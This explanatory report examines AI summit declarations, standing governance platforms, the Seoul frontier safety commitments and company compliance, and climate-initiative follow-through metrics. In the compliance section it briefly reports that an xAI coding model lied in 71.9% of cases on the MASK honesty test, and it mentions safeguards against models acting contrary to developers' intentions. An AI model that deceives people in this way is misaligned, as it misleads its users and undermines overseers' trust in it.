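# Standing multi-stakeholder platforms for AI safety and governance, and whether they turn conference statements into sustained research

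## What a standing platform is and how it differs from a summit declaration

A standing platform for AI safety and governance is a body that works only on that theme, has members and a work programme, and continues between conferences. Many are multi-stakeholder, meaning at least two of four groups (government, industry, research and civil society) share the work. Their founders tend to promise joint research, seminars or technical standards. They often do so at a conference where governments and companies are also adopting a declaration on much the same subject, so the two are easy to confuse.

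A summit declaration is a statement or set of voluntary commitments, without legal force, that participants adopt at a conference. One example is the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which some 90 countries and international organisations signed, including the United States and China, according to the Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks.

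Most standing platforms, like summit declarations, cannot legally bind anyone. The practical difference is that a platform normally has a secretariat, the paid staff who run its work between meetings. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo for summit organisers, suggests that a secretariat for the AI summits could handle logistics and communications, and keep track of commitments so that someone follows them up.

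People also use the word "platform" more loosely than this. In the statement *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Swiss ambassador Schneider counts the UN's Internet Governance Forum and the AI for Good Summit among existing dialogue platforms. Such an annual event is a standing platform in the narrower sense only if a body carries a work programme from one year's meeting to the next.

"Standing" is also a matter of degree, since mandates run out. The UN General Assembly has mandated a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, has a mandate to meet only once more. Because the panel has 40 members and an annual report to write, it is a standing platform for as long as its remit lasts, whereas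 the Dialogue looks more like a pair of conferences.

A body that calls itself multi-stakeholder may invite groups to speak without giving them a share in the work. The New Delhi organisers put civil society sessions on the main agenda, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found that these discussions had little effect on the decisions, and that the organisers kept civil society out on the day the Indian prime minister spoke. They advocate a larger role for civil society and ran a side event in New Delhi themselves, so their account warrants some caution. Their distinction between speaking and sharing in the work is still the right one to apply to any such body.

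### The AI summits, 2023 to 2028

The best-known declarations on AI come from one series of international meetings.

| Summit | Dates | Participation | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | 27 countries and the EU, besides the host | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, South Korea | 21–22 May 2024 | The same group | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by companies |
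| Paris, France | 10–11 February 2025 | Over 90 countries expected | Summit statement, without the United States |
| New Delhi, India | 16–20 February 2026 | Open to the public; about 300,000 people | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 | Planned | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028, no date yet | Announced | – |

The summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul dealt with safety. The Paris organisers changed the name to "AI Action Summit". *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reads the change as a turn towards AI adoption. The New Delhi summit went further in that direction, and Brookings thought it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

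The plans for the 2027 summit in Geneva are firm. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which the Swiss communications office published on 14 August, gives the June dates and counts the meeting as the fifth in the series. The arrangements for 2028 rest on announcements. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, had named the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in New Delhi as the 2028 host and as a partner for Geneva. Two days later, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, described the UAE's role in Geneva as that of co-chair. Hickok and colleagues still called the Emirati role unconfirmed in April, and BAKOM's August page mentions no co-chair.

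The summit series has met four times in under three years, but it is not a standing platform, at least by the definition above. It has no settled membership, because the host has usually decided whom to invite, and no programme carries over, because the host also sets the agenda. The choice of host is improvised too. Switzerland declared its interest in January 2026 and, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting a few weeks later. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update of the earlier memo, still describes the secretariat as ad hoc. Hickok and colleagues add that there is no framework for tracking deliverables from one summit to the next.

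There is a decent case for keeping summits informal. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues credited part of the summits' early success to the lack of formal structure. Each host could shape its own event, which brought in heads of state, and the next summit served as a deadline. In Seoul, for example, companies promised to present their risk-management frameworks in Paris. But such a deadline depends on when the next host holds its summit and what that host cares about. The gap between summits has grown from under seven months (Bletchley Park to Seoul) to a year (Paris to New Delhi), and will reach sixteen months (New Delhi to Geneva). By the time the Seoul promises came due, the French hosts had shifted the summit's focus to other topics.

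Building a permanent office now would also reverse the usual order, as the 2025 memo points out. Governments normally found an organisation first, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings. The UN climate convention followed this order, and its secretariat organises the annual COP conferences. Starting with summits is cheaper and more flexible at first, but participants still have to negotiate membership, money and rules, and by then they are used to working without them. Swiss officials do seem to want some of this structure. According to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026), they have made "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance a priority for Geneva.

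### From statement to effect

Evaluators of aid programmes use a results chain to trace what follows from a promise. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for people who monitor such programmes, describes the steps. Inputs support activities, which lead to products or services (the outputs). Outputs start to bring about changes (the outcomes), which may eventually contribute to a wider impact. The chain can also be applied outside aid, as OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development*, a standard reference, covers any field of public policy.

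For conference promises about AI, a more useful version has five links: statement, work plan, output, uptake and effect. A hypothetical example shows how they connect.

1. **Statement.** Ministers at a summit declare that they will cooperate on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Work plan.** Somebody writes down which tests, who will run them, by what date and with whose money.
3. **Output.** A tangible product appears that one can attribute to the body, here a published test method with results. A report, a dataset, a seminar or a standard would also count.
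4. **Uptake.** Someone outside the body uses the product. A company writes the method into its safety policy, a legislature cites it, or a recognised standards organisation turns it into a consensus standard, meaning a technical document that it approves under its own voting and comment rules.
5. **Effect.** Developers find and fix dangerous capabilities that they would otherwise have missed.

A declaration with no organisation behind it often leads to no further work, because nobody is responsible for drafting a work plan. Sometimes the declaration contains nothing specific enough to plan around. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a hostile account from a London defence think tank, describes the leaked Paris text as "bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions".

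A declaration can get further if the signatories do the work themselves. The Seoul commitments were specific enough for each company to write its own safety framework without a platform. The results were mixed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society tracker that judged six firms fully compliant, four partly compliant and six short of what they had promised. A summit can also lead to a separate body taking on the work. Bletchley Park led to the commissioning of an international scientific report on AI safety, and Paris saw the launch of Current AI, a foundation that Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* describes as a global incubator for AI as a public good. Any results in such cases are evidence about these bodies as much as about the declarations.

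A platform can stop at any of the later links, and the remedy depends on which one. If a body has a plan and no outputs, it probably lacks money or staff, or its members were never serious about the plan. If it publishes reports that nobody uses, it may have chosen the wrong topic or failed to involve the people who were supposed to use them. ALNAP's *Glossary*, written for evaluators of humanitarian aid, defines outputs as the products, goods and services that come out of an intervention, while outcomes can include changes in the policies and practices of other organisations. Uptake is an early outcome in this sense, and the body does not control it as it controls its outputs, because uptake depends on other people.

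The effect of a standing platform or a summit declaration is the hardest thing to establish about it. If a company tests its models more carefully in 2027 than in 2025, the reason may be a platform's method, a new law, a bad incident or a competitor's example, and will usually be a mixture of these.

Assessing a body's outputs means comparing them with what it said it would do, not just counting them. *Multi-stakeholder partnerships for implementing the 2030 Agenda* (2016), a paper for a forum on development partnerships, sorts such partnerships by core function, such as sharing knowledge, providing services or setting standards. Function-output fit is the degree to which a body's outputs match the functions it took on. A body that promised standards but has held twelve seminars instead has poor fit.

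Additionality is whether an output exists because of the platform or would have appeared anyway. If a university team finishes a paper it had already planned and publishes it under a platform's logo, the paper counts as the platform's output even though it would have existed without the platform. Outsiders can judge function-output fit by comparing the founding document with the publications list. Judging additionality requires guessing what would have happened without the platform, and the people best placed to guess often work for it.

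### Four forms of platform

One kind of standing platform is a **committee attached to a regular conference**. The conference's organiser appoints members to work on one theme and gives them staff, its name and a place to present their work. The World Internet Conference, which holds its main annual meeting in Wuzhen in eastern China, has such a committee on AI. The yearly event gives members a deadline and an audience, but it also tempts them to treat a well-attended session as the finished work.

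In an **intergovernmental partnership with expert groups**, governments join as members and agree on priorities, while outside experts do most of the research. The Global Partnership on AI, which Velasco and colleagues date to a French and Canadian initiative of 2018, had a formal organisation from the start and is now housed at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. This arrangement gives experts a way to reach ministries, but it also requires governments and experts to agree on a programme when they have different ideas of what is worth studying.

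**A non-profit funded largely by companies** has its own board and employees and can begin a project without waiting for governments to agree. The Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, brings companies together with academics and civil society groups. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments, which a summit secretariat would do if there were one. The obvious concern is whether such a body can closely scrutinize the firms that fund it.

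In **a network of government institutes**, each member is a public body with its own budget and technical staff, so the network needs little beyond coordination. In early 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had members from nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), plus the European AI Office. They joined to collaborate on research and testing. Every member belongs to a government, so the network is not strictly a multi-stakeholder body. It is included here because governments began setting up these institutes after the summits and because testing needs people who can run the tests. Its main weakness is that a government can change its institute's name, remit or budget without asking the others.

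### What "sustained research" means

Sustained research means outputs in successive years, on a stated programme, that others can use. All three conditions have to hold together.

"Successive years" excludes a body that publishes one report in its launch year and nothing afterward. It also excludes new bodies for now, even promising ones. The UN scientific panel presented its first annual report in July 2026, so its work can't be called sustained until it presents a second.

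The body has to state its programme before it produces outputs, because otherwise any collection of papers can pass for a plan in hindsight. The programme may change, and should when the technology does, but the body must announce the change and give a reason. At minimum, outsiders must be able to obtain and use the outputs. A method should be detailed enough to repeat, a dataset should be downloadable, and a report should show its evidence. A closed seminar fails this condition unless somebody publishes a record of it.

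The definition leaves out quality, additionality and effect, so a dull annual report would meet it. But outsiders can check it from the public record, without relying on the body's account of itself. An initiative that starts at the Geneva summit in June 2027 could meet the definition in 2028 at the earliest, and only if it still has funding. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the government wants the summit to produce partnerships and initiatives that last beyond it. It puts the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million and gives no figure for anything afterwards.

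## What AI summit declarations have led to

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments are the best test of what a declaration can do without a standing platform. Unlike most summit statements, they specified who had to act, what they had to produce and by when, so outsiders can check the results.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

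AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, gives the full text and lists the sixteen signatories. Seven are large American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest include Mistral AI from France, Zhipu (Z.ai) from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the UAE.

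Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The company had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to make specific people responsible for these commitments, to be open about how they were carrying them out, and to explain what part outsiders played in checking.

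The text let the companies set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and change their approach later as long as they explained the change publicly. It did not assign anyone to collect the frameworks, compare them or rule on whether a change was acceptable.

### Who published a framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a public list of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version of the list, from February or March 2025, has eleven entries. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, though xAI's was only a draft. The eleventh came from Magic, one of four companies that joined after Seoul. By March, METR (2025) had added Nvidia, another late signatory, for a total of twelve.

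Ten out of sixteen is a respectable result for a promise without penalties, and the deadline probably caused some of it. METR's August 2024 comparison of existing policies covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR had nine more. At least Anthropic's first framework was not a result of the summit, since it was published earlier, in September 2023.

The number of companies with published safety policies stopped rising after March 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists the same twelve companies. A later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu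 still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers. The summits seem to have put little pressure on companies that missed the deadline to publish afterward.

Publishing a framework was also not enough to meet all of the Seoul commitments. ITU takes its compliance figures from the Seoul Commitment Tracker by The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that rated only six of the sixteen companies fully compliant. The group announced its results nine days after the deadline. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group judged that Meta fell short even though it had published a framework, and found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those it counted as compliant.

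### What the frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 comparison shows which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. Several correspond closely to passages in the Seoul text.

| Promise in the Seoul text | Closest element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Model weight security | 11 |
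| Do not deploy if risks stay too high | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Do not develop if risks stay too high | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Assign roles and responsibilities | Accountability | 12 |

(A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

The companies did best on promises that required little of them. All twelve describe some form of accountability, but only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) say they would halt both development and deployment. Five others cover one or the other, and Cohere's framework covers neither. The missing capability thresholds are less clearly a breach, because the Seoul text allows a company to define its thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk.

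METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored how well the same twelve companies' frameworks covered 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores are not as bad as they look. The Seoul text never asked companies to match the nuclear industry, which has had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their "peer ceiling" is more informative. It is the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion, and it was 54%, three times the median. The typical company could therefore have written a much stronger framework by copying what its competitors had already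 published.

Outsiders often can't tell from the companies' frameworks whether a company has broken its own. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

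### Whether the companies kept to them

A few commitments were worded precisely enough to test. Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's monitoring. In August 2025, six months late, xAI replaced its draft framework with a fuller version. Under the new version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

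OpenAI's case was a dispute over how to interpret its own framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics said this classification required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

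In the same month, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, which dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies now made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

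The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, but it allows companies to revise their approach if they give reasons, and Anthropic gave its reasons in public. People can therefore argue over whether dropping the pause was a permitted revision or a broken promise, and the governments that announced the commitments gave nobody the authority to decide. METR's *Published company policies* shows four versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, so even following the changes takes regular work.

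The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both campaign on AI safety, so they would probably decide ambiguous cases against the company. But the xAI numbers and the text of Anthropic's new framework do not depend on their judgement.

The commitments later reappeared in legislation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million if they violate it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised in Seoul, has signed the code. Velasco and colleagues count the European code among the initiatives that built on the summit commitments.

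This is uptake in the full sense, and probably the best argument for the Seoul declaration. But others deserve part of the credit. Anthropic had shown before the summit that a company could write such a framework, and legislators supplied the legal force that the summit lacked. The laws also have some of the same weakness as the voluntary system, since companies still write the rules. According to Gallagher, Anthropic met the Californian requirement with a separate, thinner document instead of its detailed framework.

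### The White House commitments of 2023

An earlier set of promises, which came from a government rather than a summit, shows much the same pattern. In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including outside testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images and audio. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The companies made their pledges publicly, but no body was responsible for following them up.

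In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest.

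The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract, which fits the individual companies' scores, but 22.9% in the results section.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that had good security but said nothing about it got a zero, even though only one of the eight commitments asked for public reporting. Other scores overstate what companies did. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is partly due to half the companies passing automatically because they made no image or audio models. All sixteen companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that members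 shared information about risks there.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association with a continuing AI safety programme. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports meant to help members carry out their commitments, so it may have made some difference to their scores.

This deserves little weight because Forum members are also among the largest and richest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September, but this is almost the same finding, since six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Early signing by itself therefore does not seem to explain much, though size, membership or both might.

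The Forum has made some progress on information sharing, the second of the White House commitments. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared such information. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Forum did not disclose which firms had shared anything or what kind of incident was involved. As a standing body, the Forum took the commitment further than the White House text alone could, but outsiders still had to rely on the Forum's own account of the result.

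Nobody seems to have repeated the White House study with later evidence, and newer scores use different criteria, so they can't be compared with its 53%. The best recent figures come from the Future of Life Institute, whose panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, four companies' grades had fallen, one had risen and three had stayed the same.

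Some of the index's indicators have little to do with keeping promises, such as whether a company's people endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so its separate grades for safety frameworks are more useful here. The five companies that had signed in Seoul and published a framework got between B- and D. Zhipu and Mistral, which had signed but published nothing, got a D- and an F, the same as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had never signed. Nine companies are a small sample, but signing without publishing appears to have made no difference to a company's grade.

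### Initiatives from Paris and New Delhi

The later summits produced more announcements of new initiatives than company promises with deadlines. An initiative is only an announcement until it has staff, money and a first product. Initiatives that began inside an existing organisation have an advantage in getting these.

One good example is work on AI assurance, the independent testing and auditing that would let a buyer or regulator trust what a developer says about its system. At the Paris summit, the Partnership on AI concluded that policymakers had not defined what good assurance consists of, and it then ran a year-long project with its partners. It released the resulting report, *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, in New Delhi, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*. The project reached its first product within a year because it could draw on an existing office,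 employees and members, whereas Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, had to start as a new organisation. The summits provided the occasion for the work and a date to work towards.

The United States announced a Tech Corps and a National Champions Initiative at the New Delhi summit, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a Washington think tank. The Tech Corps adapts the Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency, to give other countries technical help with AI. The National Champions Initiative would connect companies in partner countries with American AI products, and builds on an existing export programme. Because both build on existing programmes, they have somewhere to find staff. But they are American programmes for spreading American technology, and even if they fully succeeded, they would not fulfil any joint promise in the New Delhi Declaration.

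The Indian government set up working groups before the summit and has published their results on its IndiaAI website. Hickok and colleagues, writing for the Global Network Initiative in April 2026, described many of the initiatives announced in New Delhi as still in the early stages. Less than two months had passed since the summit, so this was hardly a failure. Their more lasting criticism was that the declaration has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone carries out its voluntary commitments. Without one, outsiders will not be able to tell an initiative that has stopped from one that is slow to start.

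### The dispute over a permanent structure

How much this counts against summits without a standing body depends partly on what one expects of them. In a 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, assessed the first two summits positively. They argued that the presence of heads of state had led companies to give safety a higher priority, given their internal safety teams more influence and encouraged companies to work together. They also credited the summits with the creation of national AI safety institutes.

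The memo appeared in January 2025, a few weeks before the Seoul deadline, and its contributors included people from Google DeepMind, a signatory. Later events support part of its case, since ten companies produced a document that most of them had not had before. Its further claim, that regular summits keep participants accountable, is less well supported. Companies that published nothing have faced no visible consequence through two more summits, in Paris and New Delhi.

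In 2025 the memo recommended a small permanent team, to which each summit host would add its own staff. It also recommended that a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts plan the agenda together. Ministers and technical experts would meet between summits, partly to check progress on earlier commitments.

The July 2026 update repeats most of this more urgently. Velasco and colleagues now write that the informal arrangements limit the summit series' long-term effect on policy. They welcome the growth in attendance at Paris and New Delhi, but worry that it will reduce sustained work on the most advanced systems.

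Hickok and colleagues also criticize the lack of monitoring and of predictable continuity between hosts. They are mainly concerned about civil society and academic groups, particularly from poorer countries, which can't plan or raise money for several years of work when they don't know who will run the next summit or what it will discuss. They warn that commitments may become "performative".

Little disagreement remains about whether the summits need more structure; people now disagree mainly about who should take part. Velasco and colleagues want a core track on advanced AI, for countries with major AI capabilities and the leading companies, and a second, broader track on the public benefits of AI. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together.

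The smaller group has the better case for acting quickly, since the Seoul commitments needed the agreement of the companies that would carry them out. But it has a serious flaw when it comes to checking whether companies kept their commitments. Those companies would take part in the meetings that review their progress, while the groups that have done the checking so far, such as The Midas Project and METR, might not attend. A sensible compromise would be to let the core group negotiate the commitments and have someone outside it publish the results.

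The Partnership on AI has offered to do something like this by promising to track summit commitments. It also planned regular calls with experts, starting in spring 2026, to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. It named two 2026 meetings, the AI for Good Summit and the UN Global Dialogue, as occasions to review progress with others. But it set no date for publishing a first assessment and did not explain how it would decide whether a company had met its commitments. A tracker needs both a date and a way to judge compliance, the same details that made it possible to check the Seoul commitments.

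The White House returned to voluntary promises in September 2026 with a new accord. It is too recent to have a record, but it can fairly be judged against what Wang and colleagues recommended after the first round: that each commitment specify what evidence would count as fulfilling it, that different kinds of company get different commitments, and that signatories report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months. On that schedule, the first reports would come out in March 2027. A permanent staff would then be needed to read them, compare them with the promises and publish the findings.

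## How follow-through is measured, and the record in climate and development

Researchers have been comparing summit promises with later results for almost twenty years, mostly for UN conferences on climate and sustainable development. Governments, companies and charities have launched hundreds of joint initiatives at these conferences, whereas AI has only a handful of platforms. Some of the initiatives have an office, staff and a budget, while others are little more than a list of signatories and a website, so researchers can study whether the better-equipped ones deliver more.

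### Grading 52 climate actions

In 2014 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, convened a climate summit in New York, where participants launched 52 "climate actions". UN agencies and other international organisations led half of them. Just over a year later, Chan, Falkner and colleagues (2016) checked what the actions had produced, in *Effective and geographically balanced*. They graded each action's function-output fit, or how well its outputs matched its intended functions, in three steps.

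1. **Functions.** The researchers read each action's stated objectives and assigned it up to three of 12 functions, such as spreading knowledge, planning policy or developing products.
2. **Outputs.** They collected the tangible products that they could attribute to each action and sorted these into 26 types, including events, publications, standards and physical installations.
3. **Grade.** They compared outputs with functions and gave one of four grades: no output, output that matched none of the functions, partial fit (output for some functions) or full fit (output for all of them).

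Most of the data came from public announcements and websites. The team also sent out a survey covering all 52 actions, received replies for 25, and had several people grade some of the same actions to check that their grades agreed.

Of the 52 actions, 29% (about 15) showed full fit and 36% (about 19) showed partial fit. The other 18 or so had produced nothing relevant to their purpose. Chan and colleagues found these results encouraging for such young initiatives.

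Results varied widely by field. Nearly 90% of the energy actions had full or partial fit, compared with 52% of those in agriculture. Of the resilience actions, which were meant to help people cope with climate change, 71% had produced nothing. These percentages are based on small numbers, since the 52 actions were spread over eight fields.

A head start explains part of the difference. Two of the successful energy actions, the Global Fuel Economy Initiative and en.lighten, were running before the summit. Two others, the Africa Clean Energy Corridor and the SIDS Lighthouses Initiative, belonged to the International Renewable Energy Agency and didn't have to set up an organisation first. But most agriculture actions were as new as the resilience ones and still did better, so age can't be the whole explanation. Resilience was also an unfamiliar subject at climate summits, and the resilience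 actions' slow start may partly reflect harder aims.

A weakness of this method is that it measures each action against its own promises, so founders could get a better grade by promising less. A body that keeps its only promise gets full fit, while one that keeps two of its three promises gets only partial fit.

### From grades to a score

Much the same group of researchers later replaced the four grades with a number between 0 and 1. Kuramochi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Climate Action 2022*, a report from the NewClimate Institute and two research partners, explain the idea with an initiative that promises training and campaigning. It should produce something like training events for the one function and campaign material for the other. The formula is in Chan, Reyes de La Lanza and colleagues, in *CoAct Database indices*, a technical note for the current version of the group's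 database:

score = functions with at least one fitting output ÷ all functions of the initiative

An initiative that ran training events but no campaign would therefore score 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. The researchers calculate a score for each year, so it falls if the initiative stops its activities. This makes it more useful than a single grade for judging whether work is sustained.

The note sorts scores into four bands. Scores up to 0.25 are low, and the researchers describe such an initiative as "largely a paper promise". Scores up to 0.50 are medium-low, those up to 0.75 are medium-high, and anything above that is high. Other publications apply these labels differently. The note's table puts a score of exactly 0.5 in the medium-low band, but *Feedback to the Climate High-Level Champions and the Marrakech Partnership* (Chan, Boran and colleagues, 2025) counts it as medium-high. *Methodological Annex*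 (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026), which explains the NewClimate Institute's newer fact sheets, uses only three bands and calls everything above 0.66 high. An initiative that fulfils two of its three functions is therefore medium-high on the four-band scale and high on the three-band scale, so it is safer to compare scores than labels.

What counts as a fitting output matters more than the bands. The note lists the accepted outputs for each of the 12 functions. These are the main ones for the functions that a research platform would be likely to claim:

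| Function | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Producing knowledge | A research publication; a database; organising or attending a scientific event |
| Spreading knowledge | Teaching material; a database; various events; a working website or social media account |
| Training | Teaching material; an event for a general audience |
| Planning policy | A policy publication; a policy tool; organising or attending a policy event |
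| Setting standards | A published standard |

This is strict for standards and very lenient for research. Suppose a platform promises to produce research, spread it and set standards. In its first year it sends someone to a scientific conference and keeps its website running, but publishes no research. It has a fitting output for two of its three functions, so it scores 0.67, which falls in the band the note describes as "clearly implementing its commitment(s)".

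A score near zero is therefore a bad sign for a research body, but a high score is hard to interpret without examining the outputs behind it. Chan and colleagues warn that even a full score is only a precondition for real effects. They also describe the score as "the likelihood that an initiative will meet its social and environmental goals", which overstates what it measures. A score of 0.67 is a share of functions, and interpreting it as a likelihood would require knowing how often initiatives with that score went on to meet their goals.

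The score also doesn't measure where outputs appeared, so an action could have full fit even if it delivered to different people from those it was meant to help. In the study of the 2014 summit, low-income and lower-middle-income countries made up nearly half of the places where actions were planned, but only 37% of the places where they produced something. The share of high-income countries rose from about 25% to 40%.

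### What the audits found

The oldest figures cover the partnerships presented at the UN's World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in 2002. Chan and colleagues report these figures from two earlier studies. Four years after the summit, 65% of the partnerships were still looking for funding. After eight years, 43% were performing poorly, and many of those had produced nothing.

Chan and colleagues present the roughly 35% of 2014 actions without a fitting output as progress from that 43%, but the comparison is shaky because the 2014 actions were assessed after a shorter time. They had less time to produce anything, but also less time to run out of money or lose their backers' interest. A partnership that published something in its first year and then closed could look fine after one year and poor after eight.

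Fourteen of the 52 actions from 2014 set out to provide or raise funds, and only four of those had done so by the time of the study. More than half of the 52 had no dedicated staff or secretariat, and 44% had arrangements for monitoring their own progress.

Later and larger audits are less encouraging. *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits* (Chan, Hale and colleagues, 2022) studied 276 initiatives and found no improvement among those from more recent summits, and so no sign in their outputs that organisers had learned from earlier failures.

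In the same year, Kuramochi and colleagues examined 601 initiatives that had started since 2013. About 60% of them, some 360, had generated no relevant output, yet the researchers counted 85% as still active. Both figures can be true because a target dated 2022 or later could be enough for an initiative to count as active, even if it had done nothing.

They also found that the share of good performers had fallen since 2019. The pandemic may have contributed by stopping training courses and building work, but outputs tied to a particular place had already begun to decline in 2019. The initiatives may also have done the easy things first.

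The newest initiatives in the sample were less well equipped than the older ones. Of 36 that started work on reducing emissions in 2021, nine (25%) had monitoring arrangements, against 51% of older initiatives. At the older rate, about 18 would have had them. The gap in staffing was much smaller, at 44% against 48%, a difference of one or two initiatives among the 36. Some of the new initiatives may not have had time to set these up yet.

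More recent data show little change. The average score rose until 2018 and has stagnated since, according to the CoAct Database website, with fewer initiatives in the top band and more in the middle and lower bands. Preliminary data in the researchers' 2025 submission to the UN's climate champions, who promote such initiatives, also show no marked improvement over the years.

Two features of the data make this trend hard to interpret. The yearly averages in the submission include only initiatives active in that year, so an initiative that closes no longer pulls the average down. The set of initiatives has also changed between publications. An earlier analysis covered 297, the 2022 report covered 601, and *Ten years of Global Climate Action* (2025) covered 387. The average can therefore change even if no initiative has become better or worse.

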